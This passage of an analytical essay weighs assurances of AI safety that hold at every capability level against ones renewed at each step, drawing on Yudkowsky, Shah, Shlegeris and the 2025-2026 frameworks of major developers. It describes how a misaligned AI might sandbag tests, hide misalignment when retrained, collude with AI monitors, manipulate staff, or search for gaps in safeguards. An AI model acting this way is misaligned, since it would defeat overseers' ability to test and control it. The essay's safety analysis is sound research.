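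Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, rejects the shortcut for more practical reasons in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He expects AI to improve unevenly, so by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, companies will already be using powerful AI in dangerous settings. He also doubts that one brilliant idea will solve the problem, and good ideas take time to spread. For example, researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method of computing digital fingerprints for files, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

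### Ordinary safety engineering

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued since 2025 that AI is a normal technology, more like electricity than a new species. They expect it to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. The harm an AI can do depends on the power people give it as well as its abilities, so they would rely on familiar precautions such as audits, monitoring, designs that fail safely, and giving each program only the access it needs. If they are right, nobody has to make the AI itself safe at every level of capability.

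This argument depends on having a lot of time for trial and error. Barak uses aviation to show how much. About one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but cutting deaths per kilometre roughly a hundredfold took 50 years. He compares AI's progress to going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. Airlines can also measure safety by counting safe landings, whereas a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

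Barak wants AIs that follow a detailed specification, and follow its spirit where its wording doesn't cover a case, even if an attacker controls some of what they read. He doesn't ask for a guarantee at every level of capability. For high-stakes uses, he wants developers to be able to reach as many "nines" of reliability as they need by spending more on safety. He says nobody knows how to do this yet.

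A target failure rate has the advantage that developers can make partial progress towards it, but it doesn't measure whether failures happen together. At one failure in ten million requests, an AI that handled a billion requests a day would fail about a hundred times a day. People could tolerate that if the failures were small and unrelated, as most software failures are, but not if they were a hundred copies of the AI working towards the same end.

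Barak also thinks the danger from a misaligned AI depends on how powerful it is compared with everyone else, and that there is no fixed level of intelligence above which it means doom. North Korea's present weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He likewise thinks humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence if aligned ones were stronger overall.

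This is a problem for a standard that considers capability in isolation, since the same AI could be deadly in one world and manageable in another. But developers would still need techniques that work on superintelligent systems, because Barak's balance holds only if most of those systems are reliably aligned. If developers had trained them all the same way, one flaw in the method might make many of them misaligned at once.

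### Ranking techniques and discarding them

The premise that an unmeetable demand can't rank techniques is true if the demand is a pass mark, since every technique fails, but less true if it is an ideal that techniques can approach. Engineers rate engines by how close they come to the thermodynamic limit on efficiency, even though real engines don't reach it. Researchers could likewise compare alignment techniques by how capable an AI has to be before each one fails, even if all of them fail eventually.

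The worry about discarding useful techniques has a good example in Shah's exchange with Demski. Boltzmann rationality is a common model of how people make choices, and AI systems use it to work out what people want. It assumes that people usually pick better options but sometimes make mistakes. If $R(a)$ is how much people value option $a$, the chance that they choose it is proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, where the positive number $\beta$ measures how reliable they are. With two options,

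$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\beta\,(R(a) - R(b))}$$

Demski objected that this model must treat the most common choice as the best one. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. If 60% say 10 cents and 40% say 5, the model implies that people value the answer "10 cents" more, by $\ln(1.5)/\beta$, or about $0.41/\beta$. More answers in the same proportions only strengthen that inference.

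Shah agreed that Boltzmann rationality would fail in a sufficiently capable system and said that developers should update it as they scale up. But researchers had already used it successfully to train a language model to summarise text. He added that a model trained this way might learn to read human instructions more carefully than the crude rule used to train it would. Accepting only techniques that work at every level would have ruled out a useful tool, though developers who never asked where it fails would not have known when to replace it.

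Demski would keep feedback at all levels as an important research goal, though he did not consider it strictly necessary. He compared it to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Nobody would want Bayes to have limited his rule to the few kinds of evidence that people actually meet. Demski thought that even a cap of a thousand levels would not make for better research. Shah was "super on board" with this aim and agreed that a fixed number of levels would be a bad substitute, but he questioned whether developers need to reach the goal before they can build safely.

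Some people who are prepared to work without the guarantee would still see it as an improvement. *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* describes a plan for "fairly dire circumstances" that relies on coarse tests of AI systems. One improvement it lists is theoretical arguments that a technique will scale to arbitrarily powerful systems.

Steinhardt thought that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, could not make language models fully robust against attack with the techniques then available. He was still excited about the project because he thought the researchers would learn interesting things by trying. He had once entered a competition on a similar problem and failed completely, but he considered it a good use of his time.

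## The case that a superhuman optimizer defeats ordinary margins

Defenders of the guarantee think the comparison with bridges breaks down because trucks don't go looking for the weakest joint. An AI that searches for ways to reach a goal might. They argue that a margin calculated for loads that fall by chance gives little protection against such a search. (Whether a well-trained AI would search for a way past its safeguards at all is a separate dispute.)

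### The omnipotence test

The best-known version of this argument is the omnipotence test, which an AI passes if it would stay harmless with unlimited knowledge and power. No AI will ever be in that position, so Yudkowsky defends the test with an example from spaceflight. Suppose NASA's engineers found that their code would crash, and a rocket's engines explode, whenever four planets lined up. They would call this a major bug even if the next such alignment was a hundred years away. Correct code wouldn't blow up a rocket no matter where the planets were, and a crash in one odd case suggests that the programmers have mishandled some more general one.

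He reasons in the same way about an AI that would do harm if it had unlimited power. Its developers may be right that it will never have that much. But if they call it safe for that reason, they are relying on an estimate of what the AI can't find out or do, and he thinks they have no good way to become very confident in such an estimate. He advises against basing the safety argument on these guesses. An AI that wouldn't use a dangerous option stays safe even if its developers are wrong about whether it has one.

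Developers could give an AI a list of forbidden plans, or they could use conservative planning, which allows only plans that closely resemble ones people have approved. If the AI becomes more capable and a thousand new kinds of plan open up, the forbidden list may not cover any of them, whereas conservative planning excludes them all until people approve more.

Yudkowsky still sees a use for limits on an AI's power. He thinks it is reasonable to estimate an AI's real abilities. He might also put the hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, even if the AI were designed not to try to contact anyone without permission, in case that design had failed. In his view, designers should first make the AI safe on the assumption that every such barrier will fail. They should then assume that they got this wrong, and build barriers that would hold against an AI with a realistic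 amount of power.

The AI in Yudkowsky's example does harm because of what it was already trying to do, and the extra power only lets it succeed. A critic could compare it to a bridge, which falls down under enough weight without anyone calling that a bug, but a bridge collapses because its strength runs out. The NASA example is less convincing about the remedy. Yudkowsky asks why programmers wouldn't write different code, but today's developers don't write the part of an AI that determines its aims. They train a large network and see how it behaves. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the institute's views, describes modern AIs as grown and not designed. Developers could therefore learn from the test that something is wrong without knowing what to change.

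### How a search defeats a margin

Suppose one of a greenhouse's 10,000 panes of glass is cracked. A hailstone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting that pane, and thicker glass in the other panes makes the greenhouse safer in a storm. But a burglar who can see the crack goes straight to it, so the thicker glass elsewhere makes no difference.

Now suppose that an AI is choosing a plan for some task, and one possible plan in a million is catastrophic. If it picks at random, the risk is one in a million. If it compares $n$ plans and picks the one with the highest score, the risk depends on how catastrophic plans score. When they always beat the others, the AI picks one whenever at least one is among the $n$, which happens with probability

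$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^n$$

When the score has nothing to do with catastrophe, the risk stays at one in a million however many plans the AI compares. The table also gives a case in between, where scores follow a bell curve and catastrophic plans score two standard deviations higher on average:

| Plans compared | Score unrelated to catastrophe | Catastrophic plans tend to score higher | Catastrophic plans always score highest |
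|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 63% |
| 1 trillion | 0.0001% | 19% | nearly 100% |

If catastrophic plans only tend to score higher than others, developers who watched the AI make a thousand choices, comparing a thousand plans each time, would probably see nothing wrong. If the AI compared a trillion plans each time, about one choice in five would be catastrophic. But if catastrophic plans tended to score lower than the rest, a longer search would make the AI safer than choosing at random.

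So the argument needs a reason to think that catastrophic plans score well. MIRI's reason is that, for almost any goal, an AI is more likely to succeed if it has more resources and nobody switches it off or changes its goal. Plans that prevent interference will therefore tend to score higher, even though the AI is not hostile to people. If its goal is to get a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is. MIRI compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which immediately changes its plans when an opponent blocks them. MIRI's reasoning is good for AIs that pursue long-term goals in the real world, but it is weaker if Shah is right that training on short tasks mostly produces short-term goals.

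Search can also turn a small mistake in the goal into a large one. In *Optimization Amplifies*, an essay from 2018, Garrabrant imagines drawing random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeping the one furthest from 0.499. The numbers above 0.499 have slightly more room, so the chance that the winner comes from above is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.998)^n$$

With ten draws this probability is 51%. With 1,000 draws it is 93%, and with 10,000 the winner is almost certain to be very close to 1. If the target had been 0.501, the winner from the same number of draws would almost certainly be very close to 0. An error of 0.002 in the target therefore makes little difference to a weak search but reverses the result of a strong one.

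Garrabrant concludes that experiments alone aren't enough when a system optimizes strongly, because they are good at distinguishing very unlikely events from very likely ones but not at distinguishing a probability of 99.99% from 100%. He wants a formal understanding of AI as thorough as the one engineers have of steam engines or rockets, but he doesn't ask for certainty, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

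No search can find something that doesn't exist. Garrabrant's essay opens with a puzzle about the number 82,000, whose digits are all 0s and 1s when it is written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody had found a number above 1 for which this was also true in base 6, although people had checked up to 2,000 digits, and nobody had proved that there wasn't one. A reader objected that building a superintelligence wouldn't bring such a number into existence. The same applies to dangerous plans. Making them rare gives little protection against a strong search. Developers would have complete protection if they made such plans impossible, but they rarely know that they have done so.

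### Strengthening the wrong part

Computer security has many examples of safeguards that were very strong in the wrong place. Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* describes a program that does something dangerous if given the right 20-character password. Its builder has proved that it outputs only yes or no, and never outputs yes for a wrong password. The 94 characters on an ordinary keyboard allow about $3 \times 10^{39}$ possible passwords, far too many to guess.

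But the program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right. An attacker can try all 94 first characters, keep the one with the slowest reply, and move on to the second. That takes at most $94 \times 20 = 1{,}880$ candidates, each repeated many times to average out network delays. Doubling the password's length squares the number of possible passwords but only doubles the attacker's work. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover timing. Yudkowsky likens this to building a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert, where making it two hundred metres high doesn't help because an intruder will walk around it.

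Extra protection can make things worse. In 1926 the designers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a reflector, a wheel that sent each letter back through the other wheels to scramble it a second time. The reflector also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which greatly helped the people trying to break the code. Adding steel to a bridge can also introduce a flaw, but no one is trying to exploit it.

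Yudkowsky writes that a security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack its opponents can think of, whereas a bridge engineer only needs to find one design that stays up. A long run of failed attacks doesn't prove that the next will fail. The difficulty depends on the opponent, since keeping files from a little brother is easy but keeping them from a major government takes tremendous effort. He thinks security against a superintelligence is unobtainable, and that people who somehow had it would struggle to know it.

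He therefore proposes never building an AI that wants to get past its safeguards, rather than making safeguards strong enough to hold any AI. "The winning move is not to play", he writes. In the bridge comparison, this means removing the load instead of building a bridge of unlimited strength. Critics are correct that no structure can carry an unlimited load, and he agrees with them.

### Being optimized against

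Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2021 that people assume the worst about AI for several reasons, which they often confuse. One good reason is that something is optimizing against them. Suppose ten clever people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers. Even if most harmful plans are easy to spot, the AI can look for one that all ten would miss. Closing most loopholes likewise achieves little if the AI can find one that remains. In this situation, it makes sense to assume that whatever can go wrong will, provided the AI can find it.

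Training calls for different reasoning. Developers train an AI by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's settings in small steps to improve its score on the training tasks. Some of the AIs this could produce may be misaligned and able to hide it, but gradient descent isn't optimizing for that, so the risk depends on how common they are. If half of the AIs that training might produce are aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one is about half, and any method that makes bad ones rarer reduces the risk. The possibility of a bad one doesn't justify assuming that training will produce it. Shlegeris said that he had confused these two arguments himself until shortly before he wrote the post.

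This distinction narrows the case against margins. Ordinary probabilities still apply to whether training will produce a dangerous AI, so developers who lower the chance from 10% to 5% have made progress, even though they haven't ruled it out. Partial progress counts for much less in containing a dangerous AI once it exists.

Developers can make their tests less reliable by training AIs to pass them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 out of 1,000 possible results of training are misaligned, and that tests would catch 90 of those. If developers discard any AI that fails and start again, only 10 of the remaining 910 are misaligned, or about 1%. If they instead retrain each failure until it passes, and a third of the 90 only learn to hide the problem, then 40 out of 1,000 are misaligned, or 4%, and the tests detect none of them. MIRI warns that rejecting AIs for dangerous thoughts can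 drive such thoughts "underground" in roughly this way.

An optimizer can cause trouble without being hostile. A commenter under Shlegeris's post pointed out that the users of a computer program usually aren't trying to break it, but trying to get things done leads them to unusual cases its designers never considered. In linear programming, a standard method for making the best use of limited resources, the best answer nearly always lies at a corner of the permitted region. If the designers drew one of the limits slightly wrong, the solution is quite likely to lie on that limit.

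According to Shlegeris, rejecting the worst-case assumption about a misaligned AI requires showing that the AI isn't selecting for harm, that no harmful action is available, or that harmful actions are too hard for it to find. The last depends on how capable the AI is, so it can stop being true when the AI improves.

### What the defenders do not demand

In June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one enormous task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing over a billion people. He said he was not asking for provable alignment, perfect agreement with human values, or absolute certainty, although critics often take this position to be a demand for proof. In the inequality that defines the guarantee, his threshold would make the acceptable risk $e$ about one half, compared with the 1 in 14,000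 or so that Eurocode designers aim for in a single office beam.

He set the limit so loosely because he thought current methods would fail almost every time. In his view, nearly all of the difficulty lies in making it less than certain that everyone dies, and getting the risk below 5% after that would take only slightly more work. He still thought the problem was solvable in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

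Yudkowsky also had a particular level of capability in mind. He wanted an AI strong enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, because a weaker system, however safe, wouldn't prevent somebody from building a stronger one soon afterwards. Safety at that one level is a smaller demand than safety at every level, although the level is very high and people may get only one try at it. The omnipotence test makes sense as a way to design for that level without knowing exactly how high it is.

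Yudkowsky has not softened his position on proof since. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his co-author Nate Soares answer no. They think proving an AI safe is probably impossible even in principle, and they use an attack called rowhammer to show how a proof can rest on false premises. Someone could prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program can't change a certain memory cell, but the program could still change it by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically. In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky repeats that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe.

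Some researchers do want proofs. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls for designs that would be safe even against hostile AIs with general human-level abilities or beyond, and treats mathematical proof as the most powerful tool for achieving this. It asks the same of the physical and digital infrastructure around an AI, on the grounds that computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions. The criticism that defenders want a proof of safety applies much more to this paper than to Yudkowsky, who would cite rowhammer as an objection to the paper's approach.

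Yudkowsky and Soares also say that they approve of society taking justified risks. They compare AI to a car that they think is heading for a cliff, rather than one with inadequate seatbelts. This is a different argument from the one about margins. If today's methods would almost certainly fail on a superintelligence, they fail even a modest standard at that level, so rejecting them doesn't require the stricter one. Someone could agree with this and still accept a limited assurance for AIs well short of superintelligence.

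### Certifying against attackers of limited means

The best reply to the case against margins is that security engineers certify systems against intelligent attackers by stating how strong they assume the attacker is.

Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, rates safes by how long they resist skilled testers with a specified set of tools. A safe rated TL-15 resists for 15 minutes against hand tools, drills and similar portable equipment. A TL-30 safe resists for 30 minutes, and the testers may also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. Higher ratings add cutting torches and then explosives. Only time spent working on the safe counts. A rated safe can still be opened, so a jeweller buys one that should hold for longer than the police take to answer the alarm.

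Nuclear power plants in the United States have to meet a similar standard, called the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers that a plant's operator must be able to defeat. They are well trained and willing to die, they can attack in several teams, and they may have automatic weapons, explosives, a vehicle bomb and help from someone inside. The exact numbers are secret. At least every three years, the plant's guards have to fight off a mock attack. Under the rules, the operator doesn't have to protect the plant against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign army, because that is the government's job.

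These assurances apply up to a stated level of capability, against an intelligent adversary who searches for weak points. So an adversary's intelligence doesn't by itself make such a limit useless. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this for human attackers. He says good security can force a government to send someone to break into a house because it can no longer read the files over the internet. The dispute is over whether anyone could write down such a limit for an AI and have good reason to believe it.

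### What a limit for an AI would have to state

The safe's rating starts with the burglar's tools, which testers can list because they know what a drill can do. A list for an AI would have to include methods that it might invent. The chapter on *Adversaries* in the textbook *Engineering Trustworthy Systems* warns that attackers go around a safeguard or beneath it, violate an assumption behind the design, or bribe someone who works there. People can anticipate many of these tricks because others have tried them. Yudkowsky gives a less obvious example, which is that a computer's memory can transmit on mobile phone frequencies when accessed in the right pattern. A list of the AI's tools might therefore omit radio transmission because nobody knew the computer could do it.

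Time is also harder to limit. A thirty-minute burglary rating is useful because a burglar can bring only a few helpers, but 10,000 copies of an AI can do 5,000 hours of work in half an hour. The limit would have to cover the number of copies and their speed. It would also have to allow for progress by outside attackers with their own AI. Defenders have relied on having time to repair a flaw after learning about it, and Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that they can no longer count on that.

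The design basis threat allows for an insider. Developers who used some AIs to guard others would also have to allow for one, so they would need to know whether the guards might cooperate with the AIs they were guarding. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent AIs probably could. He also thinks a superhuman AI able to communicate with people could manipulate them, which would make every employee who reads its output a possible insider. Less capable AIs may not be able to coordinate or manipulate people like this, but a developer would have to show that for the particular AI.

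Developers have some advantages over the operator of a power plant. They decide how much computing power the attacker gets, what it remembers and whether it can reach the internet, and they can stage the same attack thousands of times. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay on the omnipotence test thought developers could already set one such limit. For an AI made of several parts that check one another, they could say fairly precisely how far one part may get ahead of the rest before the system becomes unsafe. The commenter expected the AIs that design new AIs to notice if a large gap opened. The reply was that the system should also detect such a gap and stop. The two positions are quite close, since a bridge with a posted weight limit likewise combines a stated limit with a reliable way to stop.

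But the same developers want the AI to do valuable work, so they have to give it information, tools and contact with people. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* points out that building useful AI may include building powerful adversaries, so developers can't assume that their usual ways of making a product work will also make it secure.

Developers would also need a way to measure the AI's abilities that stays accurate when the AI has a reason to do badly. An AI working against its developers might hold back in a test so that they give it more access, whereas a drill can't pretend to be weak. Governments estimate what terrorists can do from past attacks and from general human ability, which changes slowly.

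Even so, governments can set the limit too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission strengthened its design basis threat in 2003, after the September 11, 2001 attacks showed that terrorists were more capable than it had assumed.

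## The case for assurances renewed at each step of capability

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission strengthened its design basis threat, it replaced an assurance whose limit had proved too low. Some researchers and several of the largest AI developers want to manage AI similarly. Each assurance would cover systems up to a stated level of capability, and developers would renew it before any system passed that level.

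If assurances are renewed at each step of capability, developers have to solve only the next problem, rather than every future one. But they have to notice each problem before it does serious harm.

### Notice, fix and continue

In the exchange with Demski under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Shah wanted developers to be able to "notice when your method fails to scale, fix the problem, and then continue". His example is a whitelist of situations in which people have decided that the AI may act. In any other situation, the AI falls back on a simple behaviour already known to be safe. Developers could train a classifier to recognise situations on the list and consult the AI only in those. They would attack the classifier, test it and examine its inner workings, and lengthen the list as they gained confidence.

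Suppose an AI orders supplies for a hospital and its list covers only ordinary restocking. When an epidemic begins, it stops ordering and calls the manager. The hospital may run short of masks, but the manager will complain, and the developers will learn that the list is too short. Shah counts this as the method failing to scale. It is a good way to fail because people quickly notice when a machine stops being useful, but they may not notice when it starts to misread them.

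The scheme still relies on the classifier to recognise an unfamiliar situation. If the classifier mistakes the epidemic for ordinary restocking, the AI keeps ordering and nobody complains until something goes wrong. Every complaint that the AI is overcautious also pushes the developers to lengthen the list.

Shah also made a claim about how long each fix should last. He had first talked about an AI with five times human intelligence, but decided that this was the wrong kind of number. He thought it more natural to say that a technique could keep working through $N$ orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of growth in computing power, network size or data. For him, the crux was whether $N$ stays about the same however large the systems already are.

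To see why this matters, suppose that a technique lasts for three orders of magnitude and that developers scale up tenfold every year. If $N$ stays at 3, they need a new technique every three years, which a research field could probably manage. If $N$ halves each time, the second technique lasts 18 months, the third nine months, and so on. The total growth they can cover is

$$3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 6$$

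orders of magnitude, so no number of fixes would carry them safely past six years. Shah offered his claim as an intuition and gave no evidence for it. Its advantage is that developers can count computing power before they use it. But he didn't know how a given increase in computing power would translate into intelligence.

Demski expected developers who took this route to arrive at something like his own scheme. They would first design safe behaviour by hand, then train the AI to score well on a measure of safety, then have it learn the measure from people, and then have it learn how to learn such measures. Eventually they would want to automate the whole sequence. He conceded, though, that if imperfect tools could align one generation of AI after another, his scheme might be just one useful tool among them.

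### The developers' frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties required safeguards to measured capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, that version set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would need, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This arrangement is almost exactly a capability-indexed assurance.

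The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names four thresholds. Two concern help with making chemical or biological weapons. A third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that sabotage by them could make a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers AI that automates or greatly speeds up research, including research on AI itself.

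OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few dangerous abilities, including those useful for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, defines critical capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

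| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer assesses risk | Every 3 to 6 months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model | Before major releases | Regularly, with an alert set below each critical level |
| What it requires at a threshold | Company plans for each threshold, and a published argument about the risk | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | A safety case before release, and stronger security |
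| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

In all three cases, the people who decide whether the assurance still holds work for the company that wants to proceed. For a grandstand, the Eurocode recommends that a separate organisation check the design. Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk report if a model has passed the automated-research threshold and the report's public version leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. A trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors can also ask for an outside review. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release.

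### Buffers between tests

A developer that tests only occasionally needs a buffer, because a model could pass a threshold between one test and the next. Anthropic's original policy set the buffer at a factor of 6 in effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The company also had to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If a test shows that a model is at least a factor of 6 below the threshold, the model at the next test is still at least a factor of $6/4 = 1.5$ below it.

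Testing on a fixed schedule gives less protection when progress speeds up. Anthropic's current policy uses a ninefold annual increase in effective compute as an example of ordinary progress. At that pace, effective compute grows threefold in six months, which is well within the old buffer. If progress doubled, which in the policy's sense means two years' progress in one, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year. It would grow ninefold in six months and exceed the buffer in less than five. A rule based on growth adjusts automatically because faster progress brings the next test forward.

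The pace seems to have changed. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR measured this on well-specified tasks, so the figure doesn't convert directly into effective compute. Anthropic now publishes its risk reports every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it has to judge for itself what counts as significant.

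In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It logs such changes publicly (Anthropic 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and said the short interval forced people to rush. In one area, it had also failed to design its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with any confidence. The three-day delay hardly matters. The missing buffer is more serious because without it the company couldn't say how far its models were from a threshold, only that it believed they were far enough. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capability grew smoothly, but said it might need numerical predictions later.

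Google DeepMind has made a similar change. In the 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. In later versions, it says that it tests them regularly.

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must sort risks into tiers, usually by capability, and include at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. They must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't set its size. The margin must allow for gains in capability after the assessment, for tests that didn't reveal everything the model can do, and for people or AIs getting round the safeguards. These are sensible allowances that a structural engineer would recognise. But each company chooses its own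 margin and explains why it is appropriate, whereas the engineer's factor of 1.6 on live load was set by a committee using data and experience.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

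### Promises that changed

The most important promise that changed was Anthropic's promise to pause. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was, in the company's words, a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

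Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. This hadn't happened yet, but Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model (one past the automated-research threshold) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards and that Anthropic's are worse. It does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. If its main justification for going ahead is the risks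 other companies are already creating, the board and the trust must approve.

The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The complaint is fair even if one accepts Anthropic's reasoning, since the pressure from competitors was foreseeable in 2023.

The argument from competition has some force because AI developers share a risk, like haulage companies whose trucks all use the same bridge. If most of them ignore the weight limit, one company's restraint lowers the risk only a little. The argument would fail if each company had its own bridge, because each could then keep its own bridge safe whatever the others did. Even with a shared bridge, competition gives no reason to think that more capable systems are safe.

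OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category and said it would handle the problem through its terms of service. Harmful manipulation is back in the 2026 document, as one of the four risks that the European Code names.

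Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk but would now release high-risk ones with safeguards. This change is smaller than it seems, because the old rating already took safeguards into account. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the update, identifies a bigger gap. Although OpenAI had listed the risks to guard against, the sections on safeguards hardly mention how much assurance those safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

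Some of the changes narrowed the range of threats covered. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that the security standard for its models at the time didn't need to cover sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. Such changes can be reasonable, and a developer that learns more about a threat should revise its policy. But when a company sets the limits it has to meet, outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed a limit to correct a mistake or because the change was convenient.

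### What happened as the thresholds came close

In August 2026 OpenAI came fairly close to doing what Shah had described. It had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and there had been an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

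OpenAI also tied monitoring to capability. Any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, now needs monitoring whenever it uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, the rule covers all use of tools. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can rule out the breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

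The pause is good evidence that a developer can slow down even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage. It is weaker evidence that developers will notice problems in time, because an incident helped prompt it, along with a measurement. OpenAI also concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework.

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that it had reached the automated-research threshold, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. It revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

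On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the company's private figures, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it. Nearly four months later, experts with access to private data still couldn't be sure whether the models had crossed the threshold.

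Five days after that review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest model had met the threshold. Renewed assurances require developers to act on forecasts, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts as confidential, so outsiders can't check them. It also acknowledged that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

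Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AIs, and ambitious security projects. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A pause in release doesn't by itself limit how a company uses new models internally, where automated research happens.

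In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends slowing AI development but thinks that pausing it is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. If governments enforced such rules on everyone, Anthropic would lose much of its reason for withdrawing its earlier promise.

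### The arithmetic of a chain of steps

Even if developers renew every assurance on time, small risks add up. If step $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of ending in catastrophe, given that the earlier steps went well, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$(1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_n)$$

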